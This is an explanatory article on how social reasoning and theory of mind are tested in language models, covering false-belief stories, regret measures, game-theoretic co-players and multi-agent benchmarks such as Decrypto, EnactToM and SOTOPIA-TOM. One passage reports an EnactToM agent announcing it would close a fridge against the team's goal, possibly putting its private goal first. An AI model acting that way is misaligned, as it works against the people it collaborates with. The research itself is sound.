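# Testing social reasoning in AI agents: recursive opponents, trained co-players and multi-agent environments

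## What a test of social reasoning has to show

Theory of mind, also called mentalizing, is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to use that inference to predict or respond to the agent's behavior. Psychologists first looked for it in chimpanzees and young children. Since about 2023, many researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, partly because developers now deploy these models as agents that deal with people and other programs. Theory of mind is hard to test for because an agent can do well among others without it, if it has learned which actions work.

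A language model can win a game without reasoning about what its opponent expects. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a version of hide-and-seek in which two players simultaneously choose 0 or 1 for fifty rounds. The seeker gains a point when the choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. Suppose a model plays seeker and wins nearly every round. It may have reasoned that the hider expects it to choose 1 and will therefore choose 0, so it chooses 0 too. Or it may have picked up on a habit of the hider's. Say the hider keeps its choice after a win and changes it after a loss, a rule that game theorists call win-stay/lose-shift. A seeker that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 then wins every round after the first, because both players switch after a match, and after a mismatch the hider stays while the seeker switches to the hider's number.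 This seeker doesn't need to know what the hider expects or even observe its choices.

Xie and colleagues recorded a similar case. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. As seeker, it averaged +38.3 points per match against win-stay/lose-shift, winning about 88% of rounds. It averaged +1.0 against an opponent that models how other agents learn, and −8.6 against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model from 2026. These results fit the habit explanation better than the mentalizing one, but they don't settle the question, because an opponent that adapts is harder to beat by any method.

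The agent under test is the *focal agent*. Every other agent in the environment is a *co-player*, which is an opponent where interests conflict and a partner where they align. The *payoff* is the score that the rules attach to a combination of actions, and a *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given a prediction of what the others will do. If the seeker thinks the hider will choose 1 with probability 0.6, then choosing 1 has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and choosing 0 has an expected payoff of −0.2, so 1 is the best response. It would also be the best response if the probability were 0.99, so a player can make the right choice from a badly wrong forecast. This is one reason why payoffs are coarse evidence of what a player has understood.

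Reasoning about others can also be nested. An order-0 reasoner models only the other player's action tendencies, such as the hider having chosen option 1 in six of ten rounds. An order-1 reasoner models the other player as an order-0 reasoner who is tracking the order-1 reasoner's moves in the same way. An order-2 reasoner models the other player as an order-1 reasoner, and so on. From order 1 upwards, this is called *recursive mentalizing*, or modelling an agent that is itself modelling you. A computer can run formal versions of it as an opponent.

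### Stories about false beliefs

Most tests of theory of mind involve no opponent. In the Sally-Anne task, a classic from 1980s child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for it. To answer "the basket", the child has to separate Sally's belief from the facts. In the unexpected contents task, the child sees what is inside a container with a misleading label and says what a newcomer will think it holds. Harder questions nest one belief in another ("Where does Alice think Bob will search?"). Researchers who write such stories call a question about the real world zero-order and a question about one character's belief first-order, so their numbering differs from the orders of reasoning in games.

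In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave forty false-belief tasks to successive language models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 90%, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Given the opening "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate".

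*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) uses that story and a second one, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Ullman changed each story in four small ways so that the old answer no longer made sense, but GPT-3.5 kept giving it.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief | Probability |
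|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Where John left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | Where John left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Where John left it | 97% |
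| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Where John left it | 99% |

Some completions depended on even smaller details. Ullman corrected an early draft after finding that a stray double space had changed one of the model's answers from popcorn to chocolate.

One objection, which appears in the account of the dispute in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), is that Ullman altered only two of the forty tasks. Ullman argues that the exceptions matter more than the average. If a machine gets a hundred products such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody reports 99% success at multiplication, because the failure shows that the machine never had the general method. That seems right as an argument against a general ability, but it leaves open what the model was failing at. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman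 Variations with a SCALPEL*, modified the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often miss the common-sense fact that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. A model that misses this could fail the story even if it can reason about beliefs.

The criticism also led to a better test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) added three true-belief controls to each false-belief story, in which the character looks inside, the label is correct, or someone tells the character the truth. Each of these four stories also had a mirror version with contents and label swapped, making eight versions per task. A model earned credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly, which would happen about once in 65,000 attempts by guessing between two words. The GPT-3.5 generation fell to 20%, while the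 June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. When a cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 had failed a very similar story in Ullman's test.

A model can pass or fail a test of social reasoning for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 models matched or beat humans on false beliefs but did poorly at spotting faux pas, a weakness that follow-up tests traced to reluctance to commit to a conclusion. Llama 2 beat the human sample on faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that this came from a bias towards calling characters ignorant.

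A second worry is that the models had seen the tests in training. *Sally-Anne* stories are common in textbooks and on the web, and *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes the early passes mostly to the presence of the tests in the training data. Kosinski had tried to guard against this by having an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new stories in August 2021, the month before the models' training data ended. But newly written stories can still follow a familiar plot. Test-writers responded with balanced sets of unpublished questions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B fell to slightly above chance on one of these sets.

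Newer models have closed much of the gap. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 scored 99% on Big-ToM, a set of first-order stories in natural language. On Hi-ToM, whose questions nest up to four beliefs deep, it scored 77.75% overall, and its lowest score was 60%, on second-order questions. Lei and colleagues then added a procedure that lists who was present at each event and uses the list to build the characters' nested views. With this procedure, GPT-5.4 answered all 400 Hi-ToM questions correctly. The procedure represents beliefs in a sense, but it depends on the task description to specify who can observe what.

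Whether any such score amounts to theory of mind depends on what the phrase means. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think that much of the dispute comes from leaving this unsettled. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the answers that people give, while others ask whether it uses the same kind of computation to reach them. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing from this about self-recognition in robots or children.

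### Predicting a co-player and acting on the prediction

Story tests are also limited because they measure answers, whereas an agent among other agents has to act. Better stories cannot remove this limit. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour rationally to theirs *functional theory of mind*. Testers assume that people who have the first also have the second, so that someone who knows Sally will look in the basket will also wait for her there. Riemer and colleagues argue that the same cannot be assumed of language models.

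Their measures make the distinction exact. For literal theory of mind they count how often the model's forecast of the co-player's next action is right. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the payoff that the agent gave up over T rounds:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), for t = 1 to T

Regret compares rₜ, what the model earned in round t, with r*ₜ, what the best possible strategy against that co-player would have earned. The evaluation also includes the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best response to the model's forecasts. If that player does well and the model does badly, the model predicted its co-player well but did not act on the prediction.

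In the first experiment, language models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a co-player that made the same move every time, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Random play gives an average regret of 1.0 points per round. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the co-player's move correctly 92.1% of the time but still had a regret of 0.857. Best responses to its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.119. Several models played the three moves about equally often, which is safe against an unknown opponent because it can't be exploited, but is a poor strategy against one that never changes its move. The later Llama 3 70B did much better, though its regret was still 0.238 when the experimenters put the co-player's actual next move in the prompt.

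A model can also choose good moves without reliably predicting its co-player. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, reduced its regret against the one-move co-player to 0.074 but predicted it correctly only 63.7% of the time. The prompts may explain part of this gap, since predictions and moves came from separate prompts, and for another model, Mixtral, changing only the prompt format lowered prediction accuracy from 96.7% to 59.6%. However, Hu and colleagues cite separate work that also found a gap between prediction and action, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social scenarios but struggled to turn them into actions. The newer GPT-5.4 seems to have a different weakness. Xie and colleagues found that it made good use of an opponent's beliefs when they supplied them, but had more trouble inferring them from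 the record of play.

However, an agent can do well on the functional measure without modelling anyone's mind. The best performer in the first Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment, with a regret of 0.083, was a small learning program rather than a language model. It keeps a table of which action paid after which previous moves. Riemer and colleagues accept that such a program has functional theory of mind, because they define the ability by the problem it solves. For anyone who cares about the computation, as Hu and colleagues do, the program is another case like the mirror-test robot. The disagreement matters in practice because a table of past payoffs works only if the co-player behaves consistently. Low regret against a co-player that never changes shows that the agent adapts. To find out whether it adapts by mentalizing, a tester needs co-players against whom such tables stop working.

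### What live play adds and what it costs

In repeated play, the focal agent helps produce the evidence it reasons from, whereas a story supplies all the evidence before the question is asked. The agent also isn't given a list of who observed what. Each move earns a payoff and affects what the agent will observe next, and a co-player that is forming its own expectations will react. For example, if a seeker notices that the hider favours 1 and starts choosing 1, an adaptive hider will notice and shift towards 0. A tally of the first twenty rounds then predicts the wrong choice. A seeker that models the hider's expectations could foresee this shift, but one that only keeps a tally will discover it only after losing rounds.

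Testers have less experimental control in a live game. Kosinski could reset GPT-4 after every answer and draw a thousand completions of the same sentence. In a live game, two agents tested against the same opponent see the same history only until their moves first differ, and starting the opponent from the same random seed does not keep the histories the same after that. An agent may also score well because its early moves drew out informative replies by chance. Luck affects the scores themselves too. In fair hide-and-seek with independent random moves, the total over 50 rounds has a standard deviation of about 7 points (the square root of 50), so even an average over 20 matches can stray about 3 points from zero by chance. Testers can recover some control by replaying recorded matches and asking for a forecast at each round, as Xie and colleagues did. Every model then sees the same evidence,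 but its answers no longer affect what comes next.

### Four kinds of co-player

How much a win can show depends heavily on the co-player. The simplest co-player is a fixed script, such as one that always plays Rock, or one that picks the number 1 in 70% of rounds whatever happens. The tester knows exactly how the script behaves, and an agent can beat it just by counting how often it makes each move.

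A conditional script also follows fixed rules, but the rules depend on what has happened in the game. Examples are win-stay/lose-shift and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. These co-players respond to the focal agent without forming any estimate of it, but some models still do much worse against them than against a fixed script. The distilled DeepSeek model that played Rock, Paper, Scissors almost perfectly against a single repeated move had a regret of 0.906 per round against a tit-for-tat style player, close to that of random play.

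Another kind of co-player is a trained policy with frozen weights. It learned its behaviour before the test, usually by reinforcement learning, and its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, don't change during the test. It can still react to events within a game, often in ways that no programmer wrote down, and a tester can put every candidate agent among the same unfamiliar co-players. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, places the agents being tested, called focal agents, among pre-trained co-players that they never met in training.

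The last kind of co-player models the focal agent or learns about it during play. Q-learning programs, which adjust the value of each action as rewards come in, are simple examples. k-ToM opponents also belong here, because they use Bayesian learning to model the focal agent as a reasoner of some order below k. A language model can be this kind of co-player too, even with frozen weights, because the growing record of the game in its prompt can change what it does. Unlike a language model, a k-ToM opponent computes an explicit probability for the focal agent's next move in every round, which gives testers a known belief to check the focal agent's inferences against.

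## Choosing the incentives: competition, cooperation and mixtures of the two

A co-player's beliefs matter to the focal agent only because they affect the focal agent's payoff, so a tester has to choose the game as carefully as the co-player. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a purely cooperative game, the players share a single score. In a *mixed-motive game*, which falls between these extremes, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes both extremes, but a clear majority of its test scenarios have mixed incentives, as in real life. Each kind of game calls for different social reasoning, but each also has a shortcut that lets an agent score fairly well without social reasoning.

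### Predicting without being predicted

The hide-and-seek game of the previous section is a version of matching pennies, a standard zero-sum game. The seeker has to predict the hider and also keep the hider from predicting it, and these aims conflict. To take advantage of a hider that favours 1, the seeker has to favour 1 as well, and an adaptive hider can then exploit that pattern.

The shortcut is to play at random. If the seeker chooses 1 with probability p and the hider chooses 1 with probability q, the seeker's expected payoff per round is

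(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With p = 1/2 the first factor is zero, so a seeker that flips a coin has an expected score of zero against any hider, however deeply the hider reasons. A score near zero against a strong opponent could therefore come from good reasoning on both sides or from coin-flipping on one. Zero-sum games are more informative when the opponent has a weakness, because a coin-flipper can't exploit it.

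Unequal stakes make the coin flip less safe. Suppose the seeker gains 3 points when both choose 1, gains 1 when both choose 0, and loses 2 when they differ. A seeker that flips a coin now loses half a point per round on average to a hider that always chooses 0. The safest policy is to choose 1 with probability 3/8, which loses an average of an eighth of a point per round at worst. A test with these payoffs can therefore detect agents that spread their moves evenly out of habit. But a program could calculate the 3/8 from the rules alone, so safe play still isn't evidence that an agent models its opponent.

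### Conventions that stand in for inference

In a purely cooperative game, no agent has a reason to mislead another. The difficulty is working out what a partner knows, or which of several equally good plans it will follow. For example, drivers can keep to the left or the right, as long as they all do the same. Agents that train together can memorise such a convention and score perfectly without inferring anything about each other.

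The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in the right order and has a limited supply of hints about colour or number. A thoughtful player considers why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment. But two agents trained in *self-play* (with copies of themselves or with agents trained alongside them) could settle on a private code, such as "red" for "play your leftmost card", that works well between them but that a new partner wouldn't understand.

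Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen, raises a similar problem with movement. The cooks have to divide up fetching ingredients, cooking soup and serving it without getting in each other's way. Two agents that trained together might learn always to walk clockwise around the counter, and either one might then keep bumping into a new partner who walks the other way. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers who don't test agents in unfamiliar social situations may mistake this kind of overfitting for progress.

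To detect private conventions, testers use *cross-play*, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. If two agents do much better with their training partners than with each other, they were relying on such conventions. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, report that Hanabi became the dominant benchmark of this kind but can no longer track progress well because recent methods achieve near-perfect cross-play between runs, so they introduced a new environment. Near-perfect cross-play also doesn't show that an agent can infer a partner's convention, because separate runs of one method may all arrive at the same one. Testing this ability requires a partner that follows a different convention and gives the agent enough evidence to work it out.

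### Belief thresholds in mixed-motive games

In mixed-motive games a player has to judge whether to trust, punish, yield to or exploit the others. Chicken is a game about yielding and exploiting. Each player can act as a dove, which gives way, or as a hawk, which doesn't. With the payoffs 3, 2, 5 and 0, the focal agent earns:

| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays dove | 3 | 2 |
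| Focal agent plays hawk | 5 | 0 |

Hawk is better against a dove and worse against another hawk, so the right choice depends on what the focal agent expects. If q is the probability that the other plays dove, the expected payoffs are

dove: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

hawk: 5q + 0(1 − q) = 5q

Hawk pays more when 5q > 2 + q, which means when q is above 1/2.

Bach or Stravinsky is a game about agreeing on a plan, in which two people want to attend a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The Bach fan gets 3 if both choose Bach, 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 if they choose different concerts. If b is the probability that the other person chooses Bach, then choosing Bach has an expected payoff of 3b and choosing Stravinsky has an expected payoff of 2(1 − b), so the Bach fan should choose Bach only if b is above 0.4. The Stravinsky fan's payoffs are the other way round,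 so they should choose Bach only if the probability that the Bach fan does so is above 0.6. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either concert, both choose their favourite and get 0.

These thresholds make beliefs visible in actions. A player that wants points and chooses hawk must think that q is at least 1/2. One choice reveals only which side of the threshold the belief is on, but the tester can move the threshold by changing the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for hawk against dove, R for dove against dove, S for dove against hawk, and P for hawk against hawk. Hawk is then the better choice when

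q > (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]

Raising T from 5 to 9 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and reducing T to 3.5 raises it to 0.8. If an agent has the same evidence about the same co-player each time, and chooses hawk when T is 9 or 5 but dove when T is 3.5, it is acting as if q lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is less useful for this purpose, because defecting scores more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the choice reveals nothing about the player's forecast. Repetition changes this, because a co-player can then punish or forgive, as the scripted bots in the next section do. In the Stag Hunt, a player can hunt hare alone for, say, a guaranteed 2 points, or join a stag hunt that earns 4 points if the other player joins and 0 otherwise. Joining has the higher expected score only if the player thinks the other is more likely than not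 to join, so even a single round reveals something about trust.

A test should place the same agent on both sides of a threshold. If the only co-player in a game of Chicken plays dove 80% of the time, hawk is the right answer, and an agent that plays hawk out of habit looks like a good judge of its opponent. Adding a co-player that plays dove only 20% of the time corrects this:

| Focal agent's policy | Points per round against 80% dove | Points per round against 20% dove | Average |
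|---|---|---|---|
| Always hawk | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Always dove | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Coin flip | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Best response to each co-player | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Every policy that ignores the co-player averages 2.5, because 80% and 20% are equally far from the threshold and hawk's advantage against one co-player cancels its disadvantage against the other. The co-players must be balanced around the threshold, which isn't always 50%. For the Bach fan it is 40%, so partners who choose Bach 60% and 20% of the time are suitable. Any fixed policy then averages 1.2, while the best responses average 1.7. Partners at 80% and 20% would make a mere preference for Bach look like social skill, because an agent that always chose Bach would average 1.5 and one that always chose Stravinsky only 1.0.

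Inferring an agent's beliefs from these choices assumes that it wants points, but a language model trained to be agreeable might play dove even when it correctly predicts that its opponent will give way. The thresholds are also exact only in a single-round game or the last round of a match. In earlier rounds, playing hawk can change what the co-player does later, which may be worth more than the points at stake in the current round.

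Choosing correctly on both sides doesn't show mentalizing either, because a tally of each co-player's past moves would be enough. To test for more than tallying, the tester has to change what the co-player expects without changing its record. For example, a co-player might have played dove in half of its past rounds. The tester then tells both players that the co-player has just seen the focal agent's record, which is hawk nine times out of ten. The tally still puts q at 1/2, where hawk and dove have the same expected payoff. But a focal agent that thinks about what the co-player now expects will predict dove and therefore play hawk.

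### Helping a partner while an opponent listens

Some tests combine cooperation and competition in one game. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which Alice has to get a secret code to her partner Bob while Eve tries to intercept it. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve can't see. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for each digit, based on the meaning of the keyword with that number. Bob and Eve guess the code separately, and then everyone sees the answer, so Eve gradually learns what kinds of hints go with each digit. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they survive eight turns.

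In one example the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, the code is 4-1-3, and the hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions, programmers can "clone" or "star" a repository on GitHub, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". Lupu and colleagues chose these hints for readers of a machine-learning paper, who would probably see the links. A more obvious hint for "thunder", such as "lightning", would help Bob but also help Eve on later turns.

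Lupu and colleagues use a Bayesian model of communication to show what Bob ought to consider. When he hears the hints u, the weight he should give to a possible code m is

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ P_lit(m | u)^(λβ) × [1 − P_Eve(m | u)]^(λε)

P_lit is the probability of the code given the plain meaning of the hints, and P_Eve is the probability that Eve would guess that code. λ reflects how reliably Alice picks good hints, while β and ε reflect how much a misunderstanding and an interception would harm the team. Suppose all three equal 1 and two codes fit the hints equally well, but Eve would guess the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. Bob then weights the codes 0.2 to 0.9, so he should put about 82% on the second. If Alice had meant the first, she would probably have avoided hints that made it easy for Eve to guess. Bob therefore needs a model of Alice's model of Eve.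 On the eighth turn, if Eve has no interceptions yet, one interception can't make the team lose, so ε is 0 and Bob can ignore her.

In practice, shared conventions can replace this reasoning, as they can in Hanabi. Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that use GloVe and Word2Vec, two older systems that represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. The program playing Alice picks a hint at random from the K words closest to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword, and the program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. If both use the same system, Bob never makes a mistake. But the two systems can disagree about which words are close. "Oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire" in GloVe but isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec. When K was above 128, most games between programs using different systems ended in miscommunication.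 At K = 16 the programs worked well with each other and outperformed every language model in the main comparison, but neither the GloVe nor the Word2Vec program won any of ten games when it had to decode hints written by people.

Language models also had trouble with human partners. Human pairs won 40% of ten games against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. When Lupu and colleagues replayed these games with a language model in place of the human decoder, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did best, winning 17%, and no other model won more than 7%. Ten games are too few to measure the gap precisely. Knowledge of words and popular culture also affects the score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model reasons poorly about other players.

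Lupu and colleagues therefore built more direct tests of theory of mind into the game. One adapts the unexpected contents task, with the keywords as the hidden contents. They asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords. In separate prompts, they revealed the keywords and asked what she had thought they were before, or what a second interceptor who had not seen them would think they were. They used only turns on which the first guess was wrong. To pass the weak version, the model only had to give an answer other than the true keywords, and most models usually did. To pass the strong version, it had to repeat its original wrong guess, and no model did this more than 10% of the time. The strong version is a doubtful test of belief reasoning, though, because many sets of four words can fit the same hints, and a model that saw the same evidence again could reasonably choose a different set.

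The other test asked the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B almost always predicted that she would. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no past hints and can only guess among 24 codes. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. This looks like a failure of perspective-taking, because the models treated their own knowledge as Eve's. It also suggests that they weren't using their predictions to choose hints, since an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should choose different ones. Llama did better on this measure, although it predicted Eve's exact guess less accurately than the other models did.

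The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares these gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits the perspective-taking errors better than the keyword task, because most models passed the weak version of that task, which young children typically fail. The paper's most surprising claim is that newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 did worse than older models on some of these tasks. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so extending the claim to current models would require new tests.

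### Deciding whom to tell

In Decrypto everyone knows from the start who shares the secret, but in a household or an office an agent also has to work out who lacks which fact and whether they need it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in simulated 3D homes. Most of the tasks are for teams of three. Every task has rooms that some agents can't enter, a limit on messages, and facts that only some agents know. In one task, agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but spent fifteen turns on other jobs before telling anyone. Meanwhile agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 to put the frame there. The correction came just as the episode was ending.

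The same tasks measure actions and beliefs separately. A team succeeds functionally if all the objects end up in the right place or state. After each episode, the agents also answer questions about what the others know, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in. To stop poor navigation from looking like poor social reasoning, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all private facts revealed to everyone and threw out those the agents still failed. Without this filter, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

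On the hard half of the benchmark, seven models averaged about 5% on the tasks and 45% on the belief questions when each attempt was scored separately. When success was required in all three attempts, the averages were 0% and about 16%. Comparing the 0% with the 45% exaggerates the gap between actions and beliefs because it applies the stricter standard only to actions.

The gap also depends on which tasks the models face. On the standard half, they averaged about 19% on both measures, and four of the seven, including both Gemini models, did better at acting than at answering. An AI wrote the tasks for both halves after seeing example tasks, most of which recent models had failed. The share of failed examples was higher for the hard half, so some of the gap there may come from this selection. Juneja and colleagues describe each half as having 150 tasks, but the overall scores for repeated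 attempts move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40. They also counted missing runs as failures for three of the models.

In a manual check of 40 failures, 37 were attributed to problems such as withheld facts, wasted messages and requests that a partner couldn't carry out. But failures in some of the mixed-motive tasks are hard to interpret. Juneja and colleagues describe the private goals as compatible with the shared goal, yet in one of their examples the team needs a fridge open at the end and one agent's private goal is to have it closed. That agent told the others it would close the fridge and then did so. Juneja and colleagues treat this as a failure to anticipate how teammates would respond, but the agent may have put its private goal first. Unless a test specifies how much each goal is worth, we can't tell which explanation is right.

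*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on secrets. It has 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents can post to the whole group or send private messages. Each agent can share some facts with everyone and others only in private messages, and must keep some to itself. In a scenario about layoffs, the human resources agent has to give the manager and the finance agent the information they need without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. The agents' goals also hint at secrets that others hold, which gives them a reason to pry.

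An agent could protect every secret by saying nothing. To rule out this shortcut, YS et al. combine four measures: whether agents share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they need, get it quickly, and avoid serious leaks. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero. GPT-5 did best, with 0.62 out of 1. Across all models and prompts, scores were lower for asking (0.13 to 0.32) than for sharing (0.44 to 0.78).

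YS and colleagues attribute this difference to the prompts, which list what each agent may share but leave the agent to work out what to ask. This seems plausible, but it also means that an agent can score well on sharing by following instructions, without thinking about what anyone else knows. The agents even receive a guide to which role is the expert on which subject.

Prompts that encouraged theory of mind improved the overall score of all six models. In one version, the model used an extra call before each turn to describe what the other agents knew and wanted. In the other, it kept a running record of the other agents' beliefs, which raised GPT-4o's score from 0.15 to 0.40. However, the record also listed which facts the agent had already shared and which it still needed, so the gain may have come partly from tracking those facts. The experiment didn't separate this effect from that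 of tracking beliefs.

These scores call for caution for other reasons too. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the results don't show how well any of them would work with agents running other models. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios, checked them before people reviewed them, and judged the conversations. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B lost points partly because they sometimes broke the required output format or got recipients' names wrong, which has little to do with understanding colleagues.

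### Judging the reasons as well as the moves

Even with well-chosen payoffs, agents can make the same move for different reasons. A player may cooperate for several rounds because it wants to keep the peace or because it is waiting for a good moment to betray its partner. *M3-BENCH*, by Xie, Shi and colleagues at Peking University (2026), is an attempt to capture the difference by scoring what agents do, the reasons they give, and what they tell each other. Its 24 games are single-round games between two players, repeated games, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information, including the hidden-role game Werewolf. Eleven language models and 50 people played them with and without messages. The models' opponents included scripts such as tit-for-tat and a player that always defects, and each pairing played 50 episodes per condition.

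Fixed rules turn the moves into scores, while a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grades the reasons. A language model also labels the messages. On the hidden-information games, the average scores out of 100 included these:

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
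| Humans | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Xie, Shi and colleagues call the pattern in the second and third rows "overthink-undercommunicate". Models that wrote out long reasoning got the best marks for their reasons but much lower marks for their messages. Their report that people were more consistent than models across the three scores is true of Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, where people scored 72, 70 and 68 and GPT-5.1 scored 90, 87 and 76. It isn't true of the averages above, where GPT-5.1's scores are closer together than the human ones.

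Kuhn poker is zero-sum, although the benchmark describes all 24 of its games as mixed-motive. The action score can also measure different things in different games, including winnings, cooperation, retaliation and deception. A high score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't show how an agent's play differed between the tit-for-tat opponent and the constant defector, although that difference would be better evidence that the agent had understood its opponent.

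Claude Opus 4.5, which assigned the reasoning scores, was also one of the models under test, although Xie, Shi and colleagues report that their main conclusions held with other judges. They also accept that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, and say that the score measures the quality of the stated reasoning. The judge gives credit for modelling the opponent based on the text alone, without checking the model's forecasts against what the opponent then did, so a model could score highly for a detailed, convincing account of its opponent's thinking and still be wrong about the next move.

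## What scripted opponents can and cannot reveal

The tester knows the rule a script follows, so it is easy to catch an agent that wrongly predicts the script's moves. Scripts are also easy to produce. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which language models faced 240 of them. But an agent can often beat a script with a method much simpler than reasoning about another mind, so for each script the tester should work out the simplest strategy that can beat it.

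### Tallies and short memories

The simplest script is a biased coin. In hide-and-seek with stakes of one point, suppose the hider chooses 1 with probability 0.7 in every round, regardless of earlier play. A seeker that counts the hider's moves soon learns to choose 1 every time, which earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round, the most any strategy can average. A seeker that copies the hider's frequencies, also choosing 1 at random with probability 0.7, matches the hider only 58% of the time and averages 0.16 points.

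Counting moves isn't enough against win-stay/lose-shift, which may choose 0 and 1 equally often. In hide-and-seek, the alternating seeker described earlier can beat it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses noisy bots of this type in Rock, Paper, Scissors. After a win, one of them repeats its move with probability 0.8. After a loss, it "upgrades" with probability 0.8, switching to the move that beats the one it just played. In either case, it plays each of the other two moves with probability 0.1. After a tie, it picks at random. A player who remembers only the last round and always counters the bot's most likely move averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points after a win or a loss and zero after a tie. About 13% of rounds follow a tie, so this player averages about 0.61 points per round.

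*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models played 300-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against 15 bots. The simpler bots had a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the player's previous move, and followed it 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, largely because they found the patterns sooner. But neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) suggests that people who fail in this way may never think of the right pattern, or may think of it but fail to confirm it. Neither problem has much to do with social reasoning, so losing to a complicated scripted bot is weak evidence that an agent can't mentalize.

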